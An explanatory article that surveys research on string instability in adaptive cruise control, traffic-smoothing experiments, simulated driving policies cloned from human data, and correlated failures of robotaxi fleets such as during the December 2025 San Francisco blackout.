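A calculation with the fitted values shows how this can happen. At the longest setting, the gain is about 0.86 for a 31-second swing and 1.05 for a 101-second swing. Suppose a disturbance combines a 9 mph, 31-second swing with a 1 mph, 101-second swing, for a total of at most 10 mph. By the 17th car, the 31-second swing has nearly vanished and the total is at most 2.8 mph. After that, the 101-second swing makes up most of the disturbance and keeps growing, and from the 52nd car onwards the disturbance is larger than it was at the start.

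So even a test with many copies can mislead if it still uses too few. An engineer who tested 15 of these cars at the longest setting would see them calm the traffic and might reasonably expect 60 to calm it more.

The seven 2018 models differed widely in this respect too. In simulations of the same 6 mph slowdown, one SUV at its shortest setting failed in lines of more than four cars. A hybrid hatchback could handle lines of up to 15 cars, but every model failed in longer lines.

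### Seven cars on Dutch motorways

Unlike test tracks, public roads have other traffic. In *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Knoop, Wang and colleagues (2019) drove seven cars in a line for 465 km on 13 June 2018, from Groningen to Rotterdam by way of Amsterdam and Eindhoven. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The cars were BMWs, Mercedes, Audis and Teslas, all using their shortest gap setting. In the one car with complete records, adaptive cruise control (ACC) controlled the speed for 98% of the time on motorways.

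In one episode, the leader slowed from 100 to about 70 km/h, and the last car dropped to about 40 km/h. The speed drop doubled over six followers, an average gain of about 1.12 per car. In another, a car ahead of the group slowed to 80 km/h at a tunnel entrance, and the last car fell below 40 km/h in otherwise free-flowing traffic. The driver behind the group did not expect this, and Knoop and colleagues describe the situation as dangerous. They conclude that such systems are unsuitable for lines of more than three or four cars.

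Mixing brands did not stop the disturbance from growing. Two cars with gains of 1.1 and 1.15 still amplify it, and a line needs some cars with gains below 1 to offset the others.

The researchers also estimated fuel use over 54 minutes of driving, using a standard formula rather than measuring it. The estimates were 15.2 litres for the first car's movements and 41.2 litres for the last car's. Both figures are too high for modern cars, as the researchers point out, so only their ratio of about 2.7 is informative.

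Other tests of commercial systems mostly agree. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in Sweden in which five ACC cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react and were clearly unstable. A 2021 experiment in Hungary with ten cars, which they also describe, confirmed the instability. The results differ on the gap setting. An analysis of a shared database of such experiments found that long time gaps promote stability, whereas all seven 2018 models were unstable even at their longest setting. The cars in these tests were on sale by about 2021, and newer software may behave differently. Still, *SSP-DMGTimeNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting how lines of vehicles move, describes commercial ACC as not necessarily string stable.

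Radio links between cars can solve the problem, because a car that knows what several cars ahead are doing can react before the disturbance reaches it. In a 2014 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues cite, the same four cars were unstable with ordinary ACC and stable when they exchanged data. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports a stable line of four vehicles in which each follower used data from two predecessors. The design condition is stricter with two sources of disturbance, since the gain from each predecessor may be at most 1/2 to keep their sum from exceeding 1.

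Other engineers accept some instability in exchange for short gaps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) simulates lines of 30 identical vehicles to find where the growing demands on brakes and engines reach the vehicles' limits. In practice, such a design has to limit the number of copies in a row.

### Replacing human drivers, who also make waves

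An unstable ACC system may still be an improvement if human drivers are more unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration of human instability, a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track, evenly spaced. Small fluctuations in their driving were enough to cause a traffic jam. Later experiments, including one with a line of 51 cars, confirmed that human drivers are string unstable too.

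Researchers still disagree about whether commercial ACC is worse than human drivers at damping disturbances. Gunter and colleagues left the comparison to later work in both papers and cautioned that ACC might outperform people. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that it often does worse, because it reacts slowly and does not anticipate. Human drivers can look past the car in front to the brake lights further ahead.

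The comparison matters because replacement changes the mix of gains in the line. Let human drivers have gain g_h at some frequency and automated cars g_a, and let p be the share of automated cars. In a single lane, after n cars, the disturbance has multiplied by

g_h^((1−p)n) × g_a^(pn),

whatever the order of the cars. With an assumed human gain of 1.05, a disturbance changes as follows over 20 cars:

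| Gain of the automated car | No automated cars | 1 in 20 | 10 in 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (strong smoothing) | 2.7 | 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 (mild smoothing) | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 (same as people) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1.23 (as in the eight-car test) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 63 |

Growth stops when the share reaches ln g_h / (ln g_h − ln g_a), provided g_a is below 1. This threshold is 4.4% for the strong smoother and 32% for the mild one. A disturbance would never reach the 63-fold growth in the last row, because cars would stop or drivers would intervene first.

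The row with a gain of 1.05 describes an exact clone of human car-following. Replacing any share of drivers with such clones changes nothing, as the previous section proved, so a road full of them would have the same phantom jams as before. If a little extra delay raised a clone's gain from 1.05 to 1.07, a disturbance would be 6.6 times as large after a hundred clones as after a hundred people. Copying errors could also lower the gain. The flight-simulator autopilot of 1992 flew more smoothly than the pilots it copied, and a driving clone that lost some of its demonstrators' overreactions would damp waves they had amplified. Engineers can tell which kind of clone they have built by measuring its gain.

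The formula leaves out lane changes. It also assumes that every driver responds in proportion to the disturbance and follows an automated car the same way as any other car.

### One car on a circular track

If a single car with a low enough gain can offset twenty drivers, a small share of automated cars could calm ordinary traffic. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this on a circular track 260 metres around. Two runs used 21 cars and the third used 22. The drivers had instructions to follow the car ahead and catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves appeared in every run. After at least 45 seconds of stop-and-go traffic, one controlled car, a little under 5% of the total, changed its behaviour.

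That car tried to drive at the average speed of the traffic instead of keeping up with the car in front. A gap opened when the car ahead accelerated, which left room to hold a steadier speed when the car ahead braked. The drivers behind then had a steady car to follow. A safety rule still slowed the car whenever the gap became too short.

In run A, a computer controlled the car's speed, and an observer outside the circle set the target. In run B, a trained human driver did the same job by watching the speedometer. In run C, the computer calculated the target itself by averaging the car's speed over the past 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares the traffic just after waves appeared with the best period under control.

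| | Run A (computer, target supplied) | Run B (trained person) | Run C (computer, own target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Fuel use per km | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Hard braking | −99% | −76% | −74% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14% | +10% | −2.5% |

These figures were measured by a camera that tracked every car and devices plugged into the engines that logged fuel use. They make the method look somewhat better than it was, because they compare the wave with the best controlled period instead of the average one. In run A, traffic ran smoothly at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second. When the observer raised the target to 8.0, slightly faster than the traffic could go, the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and the wave came back. It also came back after the researchers switched the controller off. In run C, the only one in which the controller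 needed no outside help, it slightly reduced the number of cars passing per hour.

Run B is the most instructive for imitation because a person calmed the traffic by driving in an unusual way, without automated speed control. A clone of that driver might have the same effect, while a clone of the other twenty would reproduce their waves. Imitation can therefore provide this benefit only if the demonstrators depart from ordinary driving habits.

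A circular track also removes the main difficulty of real motorways, where drivers in the next lane can move into the gap that a smoothing car leaves open. The Dutch drivers around the seven-car group cut in even though its cars were using their shortest following setting. Stern and colleagues controlled only one car at a time, so their results don't show what happens if every car tries to match an average speed that the others are setting in the same way.

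### Simulated benefits at different shares

Well before these experiments, simulations had predicted large gains from small shares of ACC cars. Korbmacher and colleagues list several. In one, traffic flow improved by 13% when 40% of the cars had ACC with a one-second gap. In two others, a 20% share was enough to remove nearly all congestion or suppress jams. In another, traffic was smoother with a 10% share, and the ACC cars were string stable among themselves but had difficulty staying so among human drivers.

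These results were correct for the controllers the researchers assumed. The cars that manufacturers later sold had higher gains, so the predictions did not apply to them. A statement such as "20% of automated cars removes jams" is therefore incomplete without a description of how those cars respond.

A small share of automated cars does not always bring most of the benefit. A car that absorbs disturbances is useful on its own, but coordination depends on other cars taking part. *Optimal Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Roundabouts* (2017) simulates cars that coordinate their arrival so that none has to stop. When all cars took part, travel time fell by 51% and fuel use by 35%. In mixed traffic the benefit was not substantial even at high shares of coordinated cars, because a few uncoordinated drivers could upset the schedule.

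More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and learns which earn the most reward. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Berkeley first used it to train a controller that reproduced the circular-track result, then extended the approach to motorway and city traffic. It also describes how researchers ran such a controller on a real motorway.

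The controller was trained in a single simulated lane. The lead car repeated the recorded speeds of a person driving on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The learning car came next, followed by simulated human drivers set to be string unstable, so that waves would grow. The recordings used for training covered 8.8 hours and 772 km. The reward function penalised hard acceleration, straying from a suggested speed, gaps that were too small or too large, and the fuel that the simulated vehicles burned, but it included no reward for resembling a human driver.

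The leading car in this simulator could not react to the learning car. This is a smaller flaw here than in most uses of recorded traffic, because drivers in a single lane mainly respond to what is ahead of them. But the simulator had no lane changes, and it used equations to model the drivers behind the learning car.

Before the road trial, the team simulated combinations of twelve vehicle controllers and two methods of suggesting speeds. It compared fuel economy, flow and average speed in stop-and-go waves, at a bottleneck and in free-flowing traffic. These simulations guided the choice of controller, but their results are only predictions of how it would perform on the road.

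### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and car manufacturers, put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24. Lee and colleagues call it the largest experiment of its kind. More than 150 drivers took turns in the cars. They drove repeated loops on assigned routes and lanes and switched on the controller whenever they were in the right lane. The first cars set off at 6:00, and all of them were meant to be on the road by 7:30. Along four miles of the motorway, 276 cameras recorded the path of every vehicle, including those outside the experiment.

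The system had two levels. A central computer combined commercial traffic data with reports that the cars sent every second, and used them to suggest a speed for each stretch of road. The commercial data arrived about three minutes late and averaged all lanes over roughly half a mile. In 97 of the cars, the learned controller then chose a speed and one of three gap settings for the car's own ACC, equivalent to about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. A small circuit board entered these choices by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The car's standard ACC still handled the following and its safety limits.

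Lee and colleagues describe the share of controlled cars in the traffic as low, and the share with the controller running was lower still. The controllers were on 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% of the time on 17 November, after drivers had become more comfortable with them and the data link had improved. On average, then, about 38 of the 100 cars were running the smoothing controller on 16 November.

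The cameras show that stop-and-go waves continued on both days, as the team had expected at that share. The evidence for a benefit consists of individual episodes. One wave on 16 November shrank as it passed two cars with active controllers, grew as it passed four with inactive ones, and shrank again when it reached several with active ones. This matches the theory, but the researchers picked the episode out afterwards and call it an anecdote.

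They also point to a stretch of high fuel use at about 8:25 that day, where all the controllers were off. The following day had no such cluster of inactive cars and no similarly large area of high fuel use. This comparison is weaker because most of the stretch lies on an uphill section, where cars burn more fuel anyway, and traffic differs from one morning to the next. It is also unclear whether the inactive controllers caused the high fuel use, since drivers may have switched them off where traffic was already bad.

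These results do not include an overall fuel saving. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) gives the consortium's goal as an improvement of at least 10% in the energy efficiency of motorway traffic, and explains that any such figure depends heavily on the accuracy of the vehicle models. The cameras measured how each vehicle moved, and fuel use was calculated from those movements using equations. On the circular track, the researchers could log each car's fuel use directly.

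Korbmacher and colleagues are more positive, citing a 2025 companion study of the learned controller as a demonstration that it improved traffic flow and reduced wave formation. Lee and colleagues' results support a narrower claim, that active controllers appear to have damped some waves locally.

Research on the same road continues. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a test there of the simplest version of the idea, a single automated car in dense traffic. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths that the cameras recorded over nine weeks in 2024 to estimate how much pollution smoothing could prevent. The estimate assumes that controllers could remove the waves, and leaves open how many cars that would take and whether the controllers would work as intended among real drivers.

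### Crashes, as opposed to flow and fuel

Nearly all of these results concern speed, flow and fuel. The clearest evidence on crashes comes from the Dutch motorway test, where the most dangerous moments came when the leader braked, accelerated and braked again. Cars at the back were still accelerating to catch up when those at the front began to slow. ACC did not always detect the braking in time, and the drivers judged that they had to step in to avoid a collision.

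In the simulations of the seven 2018 models, some lines also ended with a gap of zero, which in the equations is a collision. Gunter and colleagues caution that real cars have emergency braking, which their simulations left out. Hard braking fell 99% on the circular track, which is encouraging, but those cars were travelling at about 25 km/h, and braking events are at best an indirect sign of crash risk. The CIRCLES results don't compare crash rates, and a few mornings with 100 cars would be far too little driving to detect a difference in such rare events.

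In both tests of commercial ACC in a line of cars, the driver was the last safeguard. When the seventh sedan fell below 25 mph, its system handed control to the driver, and on the Dutch motorways the drivers braked when ACC was late. The instability now causes discomfort, wasted fuel and an occasional fright, but with nobody ready to take over it could cause collisions, unless the cars' emergency systems can cope with many cars braking hard in succession.

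## Simulated roads filled with drivers learned from human data

Researchers can also test clones directly by training a driver on recordings, putting it on a simulated street, and letting it control first one car and then all of them. Waymo's public dataset makes this possible with about 500,000 nine-second traffic scenes that the company's sensor-equipped cars recorded in several US cities. A simulator starts from the recorded positions, gives each car the destination its driver reached, and hands control to whichever policy the researchers choose.

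### Three kinds of simulated traffic

In log replay, the clone drives one car and all the others repeat their recorded movements, so they neither brake nor swerve for the clone. If the clone waits two seconds longer at a junction than the recorded driver did, the car behind may run into it, although a person would have stopped. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports this sort of error in a review of all 15 collisions its driver had in one benchmark. In four, a pedestrian on a fixed path walked into the car while it was standing still or trying to get out of the way.

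Replaying recorded traffic can also make a clone look safer than it is. If somebody made room for the recorded driver, the same gap opens for the clone, even if the clone arrives so fast that no real person would have let it in. Replayed drivers also never brake in fright at what the clone does, so the simulation misses crashes in which a third car then hits them.

To exclude crashes that happen only because of replay, many studies report at-fault collisions, which count a contact against the clone only if the other car is in front of it and the clone is moving towards that car. This filter is sensible for rear-end crashes, but it would not count the crash from the first section, in which the merging clone pulls into a short gap and gets hit from behind.

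Reactive simulation replaces the recordings with drivers that respond to other cars. These drivers usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that accelerates a car towards a target speed and slows it as the gap ahead closes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes such traffic as predictable, cooperative and uniform, so a driver can do well by adapting to one formula. IDM cars can also cause collisions. In a benchmark where they follow recorded paths, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed them for 55.6% of their own driver's 187 collisions, for instance because they swerved directly into that driver's car.

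In the third kind of traffic, every car is a clone, which is full replacement. This tests whether clones can cope with one another. But clones may share a habit that works only between them, and the test cannot show how people would respond to it. None of the three kinds of traffic includes people who react, so none of the results below come from a true lone-copy test, in which one clone drives among real drivers.

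### Clones among recordings and clones among clones

Early clones drove too badly for the comparison to mean much. In *Nocturne*, Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) let one policy control up to 20 cars per scene while the other cars followed their recorded paths. The clones reached their destination 25.3% of the time and hit a car or the road edge 38.2% of the time.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested a clone trained on 30 minutes of driving, first among replayed cars and then among copies of itself. A single clone among replayed cars collided with another car in 14.4% of cases, left the road in 19.1% and reached its destination in 44.0%. When clones controlled all the cars (up to 43), the figures were 14.1%, 15.5% and 49.2%. The clones made so many mistakes of their own that replacing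 the cars around them with other clones made little difference.

Newer clones are much better. SMART predicts movement in half-second pieces, much as a language model predicts words, and came first in a 2024 contest for simulated drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of SMART on 10,000 scenes absent from their training data. The table gives the percentage of cases with a collision.

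| Human driving used in training | One clone among replayed cars: any collision | One clone among replayed cars: at fault | All clones: any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 32.0 | 25.0 | 11.9 |
| 30 minutes | 17.9 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 hours | 11.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 30 hours | 6.8 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 52 days | 4.4 | 1.6 | 6.1 |

More data cut the collision rate of a single clone among replayed cars to a seventh, but only halved the rate when clones drove among themselves. Poor clones crashed less among themselves than among replayed cars, while the best one crashed more. An engineer who measured only the single clone's collision rate would therefore overestimate how much the extra data had improved a road full of clones.

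Part of the difference arises because a crash between two clones counts once for each of them. If each clone causes a crash in 1.6% of cases and is the victim of another clone's mistake equally often, its collision rate is already about 3.2%, which leaves roughly another 3 percentage points to explain. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that SMART was never exposed in training to the other clones it meets when clones drive everything. The road users measured also differ between the two conditions. The lone clone always replaces the car that made the recording, which has the cleanest data, whereas the last column averages over everybody in the scene.

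In the all-clone test, more than half the clones left the road, compared with 1.1% for the best lone clone, and the paper does not explain why. The figure stays between 53% and 56% however much data the clone learned from, so it may reflect how the test counts these events, which is a reason to treat the whole column with caution. Simpler clones in the same paper show no clear difference between the conditions. Trained on 30 hours of data, they reached their destination without colliding or leaving the road in 68.5% of cases when driving among themselves and 66.6% among replayed cars.

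Distelzweig and colleagues kept the driver under test the same and changed the traffic around it, using 1,000 scenes they had chosen for being crowded and difficult. Their results table includes these at-fault collision rates, in per cent. The second driver learned by practising against copies of itself, without human data.

| Surrounding cars | SMART clone | Driver trained against copies |
|---|---|---|
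| SMART clones | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Log replay | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| IDM | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| Copies of the second driver | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned drivers, aggressive setting | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Learned drivers, cautious setting | 15.3 | 5.9 |

Here the clone does better among clones than among replayed people, which seems to contradict the previous table. But this measure leaves out crashes that other cars cause, the scenes are harder, and clones can brake for one another, unlike recorded cars. The clone reached its destination in only 44.7% of scenes among clones, 46.4% in replay and 34.0% among IDM cars, and it left the road in 5% to 7%.

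Changing only the other cars had the larger effect. The clone's at-fault rate varied ninefold, from 1.7% to 15.3%, and was highest among the drivers that yield most. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART's model of interaction is poorly calibrated to yielding. Cautious cars would therefore not necessarily make a road safer for a clone that learned from ordinary human traffic.

### Practising against copies while staying close to people

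The main remedy is to give clones experience of one another. In self-play, a reinforcement-learning program controls every car in the scene, so its partners are always copies of itself and improve as it does. Left alone, the copies may settle on habits that work among themselves and baffle people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky therefore added a penalty for departing from a cloned human driver. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the program maximises

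expected sum over all steps of [ reward − λ × D ],

where D = Σ τ(a) × ln( τ(a) / π(a) ), summed over all actions a. Here τ(a) is the probability that the clone would take action a in the current situation, and π(a) is the new driver's probability. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree exactly and grows fast when the new driver almost rules out something people often do.

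Suppose the clone waits at a junction with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. A driver that waits with probability 0.7 has D ≈ 0.12, while one that waits with probability 0.01 has D ≈ 3.8. With λ = 0.075, the value in the 2026 study, the penalties per step are about 0.009 and 0.29. Reaching the destination earns 1 point and a collision loses 1. Taken literally, the formula barely penalises a driver for being a little bolder than people, but four steps of barging through, which take less than half a second, would lose it more points than it earns by arriving.

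The weight λ sets how much staying close to the clone counts relative to the driver's other goals. At zero, nothing holds the driver to human habits. At a very high value, the driver copies the clone, including its mistakes, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that more weight on the clone increased the off-road rate. With λ = 0.06, their driver's average distance from the recorded human path was 0.54 metres, compared with 1.32 metres without the penalty, while the share of destinations reached fell by about one percentage point.

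The penalty applies in the situations the new driver gets into while driving among copies of itself. Many of these situations are missing from the human recordings, so the clone's predictions there are guesses. The rewards have to correct those guesses, and the results suggest they often do, since anchored drivers clearly outperform the clones they are anchored to.

In 2024 this approach reduced the gap between the driver's collision rates among copies of itself and among replayed human drivers, but did not close it. On unseen scenes, the unanchored driver collided in 8.9% of cases among copies and 27.3% among replayed humans. The anchored driver collided in 6.4% of cases among copies and 14.7% among replayed humans.

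By 2026, faster simulators allowed 20 billion steps of practice, equal to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues combined this with a clone trained on 30 minutes of human data. Their anchored driver collided in 0.2% of cases when driving among copies of itself. Among replayed human drivers, it had at-fault collisions in 0.7% of cases, compared with 2.1% for an unanchored driver and 1.6% for the best version of SMART. It kept larger gaps and yielded more. Its at-fault collisions were also less severe, with 2% changing its speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for the unanchored driver.

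In the same paper, Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some drivers only against replayed people, in effect preparing them for the lone-copy test. These drivers were at fault in 0.2–0.3% of cases in replay, a lower rate than that of any driver trained against copies. When they drove among their own copies, as they would under full replacement, the rate rose roughly fourfold, to 0.8–1.2%.

*SPACeR* (2025), one variant of the method, uses a large SMART-type clone as the anchor and rewards drivers for behaviour to which the clone assigns a high probability. All versions of the method depend on the quality of the anchor, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how sensitive the result is to the clone's faults. On the 200 most interactive scenes, their anchored drivers' at-fault rate in replay rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

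### Drivers that never saw a person

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used no human data. Their system, Gigaflow, simulated 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days, with up to 150 road users at a time controlled by the same network. To keep them from becoming too alike, the researchers gave each one a different mix of penalties for things like collisions and running red lights, and hid that mix from the others, so no driver could rely on its neighbours being careful.

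When all the copies were set to drive safely, they averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents. People in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. This comparison favours the copies, because they drove only among other copies in a simulator, while the people drove on real roads.

In other kinds of traffic, the same driver collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes based on Waymo recordings. The researchers judged only five of those collisions both avoidable and the driver's fault. At about eight seconds a scene, those five amount to one per 20 hours of driving, a far shorter interval than 17.5 years. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the scenes differ, the recordings contain sensor errors, and odd behaviour by IDM cars contributed to some of the five collisions. The surrounding cars were IDM cars following human paths,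 although the paper describes the test as driving among humans.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained a driver against copies of itself, with a much simpler reward, and its results show what can happen without that variety. Its at-fault rate was 0.5% among copies, 4.6% among SMART clones and 21.2% in replay. SMART clones are the closest thing in the study to people who react, so the 4.6% is probably a better guide to how the driver would do among people than the 21.2%, much of which may come from cars that could not respond. But 4.6% is still about nine times the rate among copies. Over 100 billion training steps, the collision rate against copies stayed near zero, while the rate against IDM cars remained about ten times higher and did not steadily improve.

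Copies of the same simulated driver can avoid colliding with each other while following the wrong rule. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system like Gigaflow on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with much smaller networks. In 63 test scenes, two copies approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the lines from the drivers changed the outcome in only one scene.

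Copies of a learned driver can do without the right-of-way rule if they negotiate at every junction, but a person on the main road relies on it and will not slow down. When the learned drivers from Tartu met the scripted traffic of another simulator, the researchers reviewed 117 of their stop-sign violations and judged 14% dangerous. The drivers also got stuck when one pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, because both braked and then neither cleared the road. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among the likely causes of the poor results.

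The training data also support the idea that a careful driver's safety depends partly on other drivers. Each driver had a randomly chosen penalty for collisions. The least careful tenth of drivers were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one of them. The other driver's level of care made little difference.

### What a realism score measures

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the best-known contest for simulated drivers, the entrant's model moves everyone in the scene, which makes it a kind of full-replacement test. *ECoSim* (2026) describes the task as simulating up to 128 road users for eight seconds, 32 times per scene. The score, between 0 and 1, reflects how probable the real recording is, judging by those 32 simulations. It combines nine features, including speed, distance to other objects, collisions and leaving the road.

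A more realistic simulated driver can be less safe. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART scored 0.755 for realism and the anchored driver 0.725, but SMART was at fault in more than twice as many collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues found that recorded human driving scores only 0.80 on their scenes, and IDM 0.67. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that on the contest's 2025 version, cars that simply keep their initial speed score 0.40, and imitation models score highest.

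The averaging means that rare events barely change the score. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the contest gives collisions extra weight because they are safety-critical. Even so, if the collision component were simply the share of simulated versions without a crash, a tenfold cut in the crash rate, from 1% to 0.1%, would raise it only from 0.990 to 0.999. A slightly more natural acceleration profile could add as much to the overall score.

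Most scenes are also easy to drive. In the data that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used, more than 70% of paths don't cross another. In replay, their unanchored driver collided in 40–65% of cases where its car's path crossed another, compared with 24% of all cases in the same scenes.

Some researchers are trying to measure populations more directly. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the contest's score covers only selected road users, and adds rates of abnormal events for everything that moves. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a scene collision rate, which counts crashes between any two simulated road users other than the car under test. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains simulated drivers with the contest's realism score as their reward. This may well produce more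 realistic traffic, but the score is then no longer an independent check on that realism.

### From nine-second scenes to real roads

We can learn almost nothing about real streets from the absolute crash rates. Ten thousand scenes of nine seconds are 25 hours of driving, or about 1,000 km at an assumed 40 km/h. At the US average rate, human drivers would have a 0.1% chance of a police-reported crash in that distance. The anchored driver had 62 at-fault collisions. Many were light contacts that nobody would report, and some happened because replayed cars cut in and left almost no room to react. Even so, the gap is far too large for such tests to show that an AI driver is as safe as a human one.

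Short scenes also leave out failures that take time to build up. In Nocturne and in the tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, the simulator removes a car as soon as it crashes or leaves the road. The wreck therefore blocks nobody, and the jam of stuck cars in the earlier example could not form.

The simulated drivers are a further problem because the most realistic ones are also clones. If they lack a reaction that human drivers have, the test will show how a new car performs among drivers it would never meet on the road. For example, a simulator full of the merging clones from the first section would make any driver who pulls into a short gap look dangerous. The test can also make a car look safer than it is if the car learned from the same recordings as the simulated drivers, because they may share a habit that works among themselves but not with anyone else.

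These studies either compare one clone with all clones or replace the surrounding traffic all at once. None raises the share of clones in steps from near zero to 100%. Vinitsky and colleagues came closest to testing a mixture. They trained drivers in five separate runs, then filled each scene half with drivers from one run and half with drivers from another. They found no sign that the runs had produced incompatible habits. But these drivers had learned from rewards rather than recordings of human driving. They also failed so often in scenes that needed coordination that, as the researchers note, incompatible habits might appear only once the drivers improve.

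## Fleets in which every car makes the same decision

By the end of 2025, San Francisco had about a thousand robotaxis from one company, Waymo. No city has replaced most of its drivers with copies of one driving program, but this fleet provides the best real-world evidence on shared failure, in which many agents fail at once because they run the same policy or depend on the same support.

When traffic lights go dark, human drivers react in different ways. Some edge out, some wait to be waved through, and some turn round, and traffic keeps moving, though badly. Copies of one program that receive the same input tend to respond in the same way. If the program stops the car and requests help whenever its confidence is low, one stopped car is a nuisance, but several hundred at once can block traffic across a city. Human drivers sometimes fail together too, for example on black ice, so the difference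 is one of degree.

Robotaxi software is only partly learned by imitation. Waymo researchers reported in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) that software trained only on recordings of human driving did well in easy traffic, and that adding reinforcement learning cut failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38%. Robotaxis in service also follow rules chosen by engineers and can ask remote staff for help. Their failures are therefore evidence about what happens when many cars run the same policy, but only indirect evidence about imitating people.

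### A thousand cars and one team of helpers

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance of asking remote staff for help in any ten minutes. If the cars ask independently, about 10 ask, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3. A manager who hires enough staff for 25 requests will almost never run short. But if a power cut makes 20% of the cars ask in the same ten minutes, the staff get 200 requests, about 60 standard deviations above the average.

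Much weaker links between the cars also matter. If n cars each ask with probability p, and the requests of any two cars have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the number of requests = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 32, while the average stays at 10. Evaluators can estimate p by watching one car for long enough, but not ρ, which describes pairs of cars.

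Requests do the most harm when they queue. Suppose the staff can answer 10 a minute, ten times the usual load, and that during the power cut 2% of the moving cars request help every minute. A fleet of 400 cars sends 8 requests a minute, and the staff keep up. A fleet of 1,000 sends 20, so the queue grows until only 500 cars are still moving and requests have fallen to the 10 a minute that the staff can answer. The other 500 stand in the road, each for about 50 minutes. The larger fleet fails because it sends more requests than its staff can answer, even though both fleets run the same software and no car amplifies its neighbour's braking the way cars did in the unstable lines described earlier.

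Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator, which asks for help when it is unsure, has the same weakness. Their proof doesn't limit how many imitators ask at once, and copies with the same models will be unsure about the same things.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

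Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its public account of the day. The cars did not learn these checks from human drivers, who have no remote worker to consult.

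Some signals failed as early as noon, but the fleet had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, the staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most of the city the next day.

That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, nearly two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but even if all of them had happened at dark signals, about three-quarters of the crossings would not have involved a long stop. An engineer who tested one car at a few dark signals would therefore probably have approved it.

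The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which summarises a hearing on the blackout, mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This must be a count of stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. People had to go and fetch a car at least 63 times.

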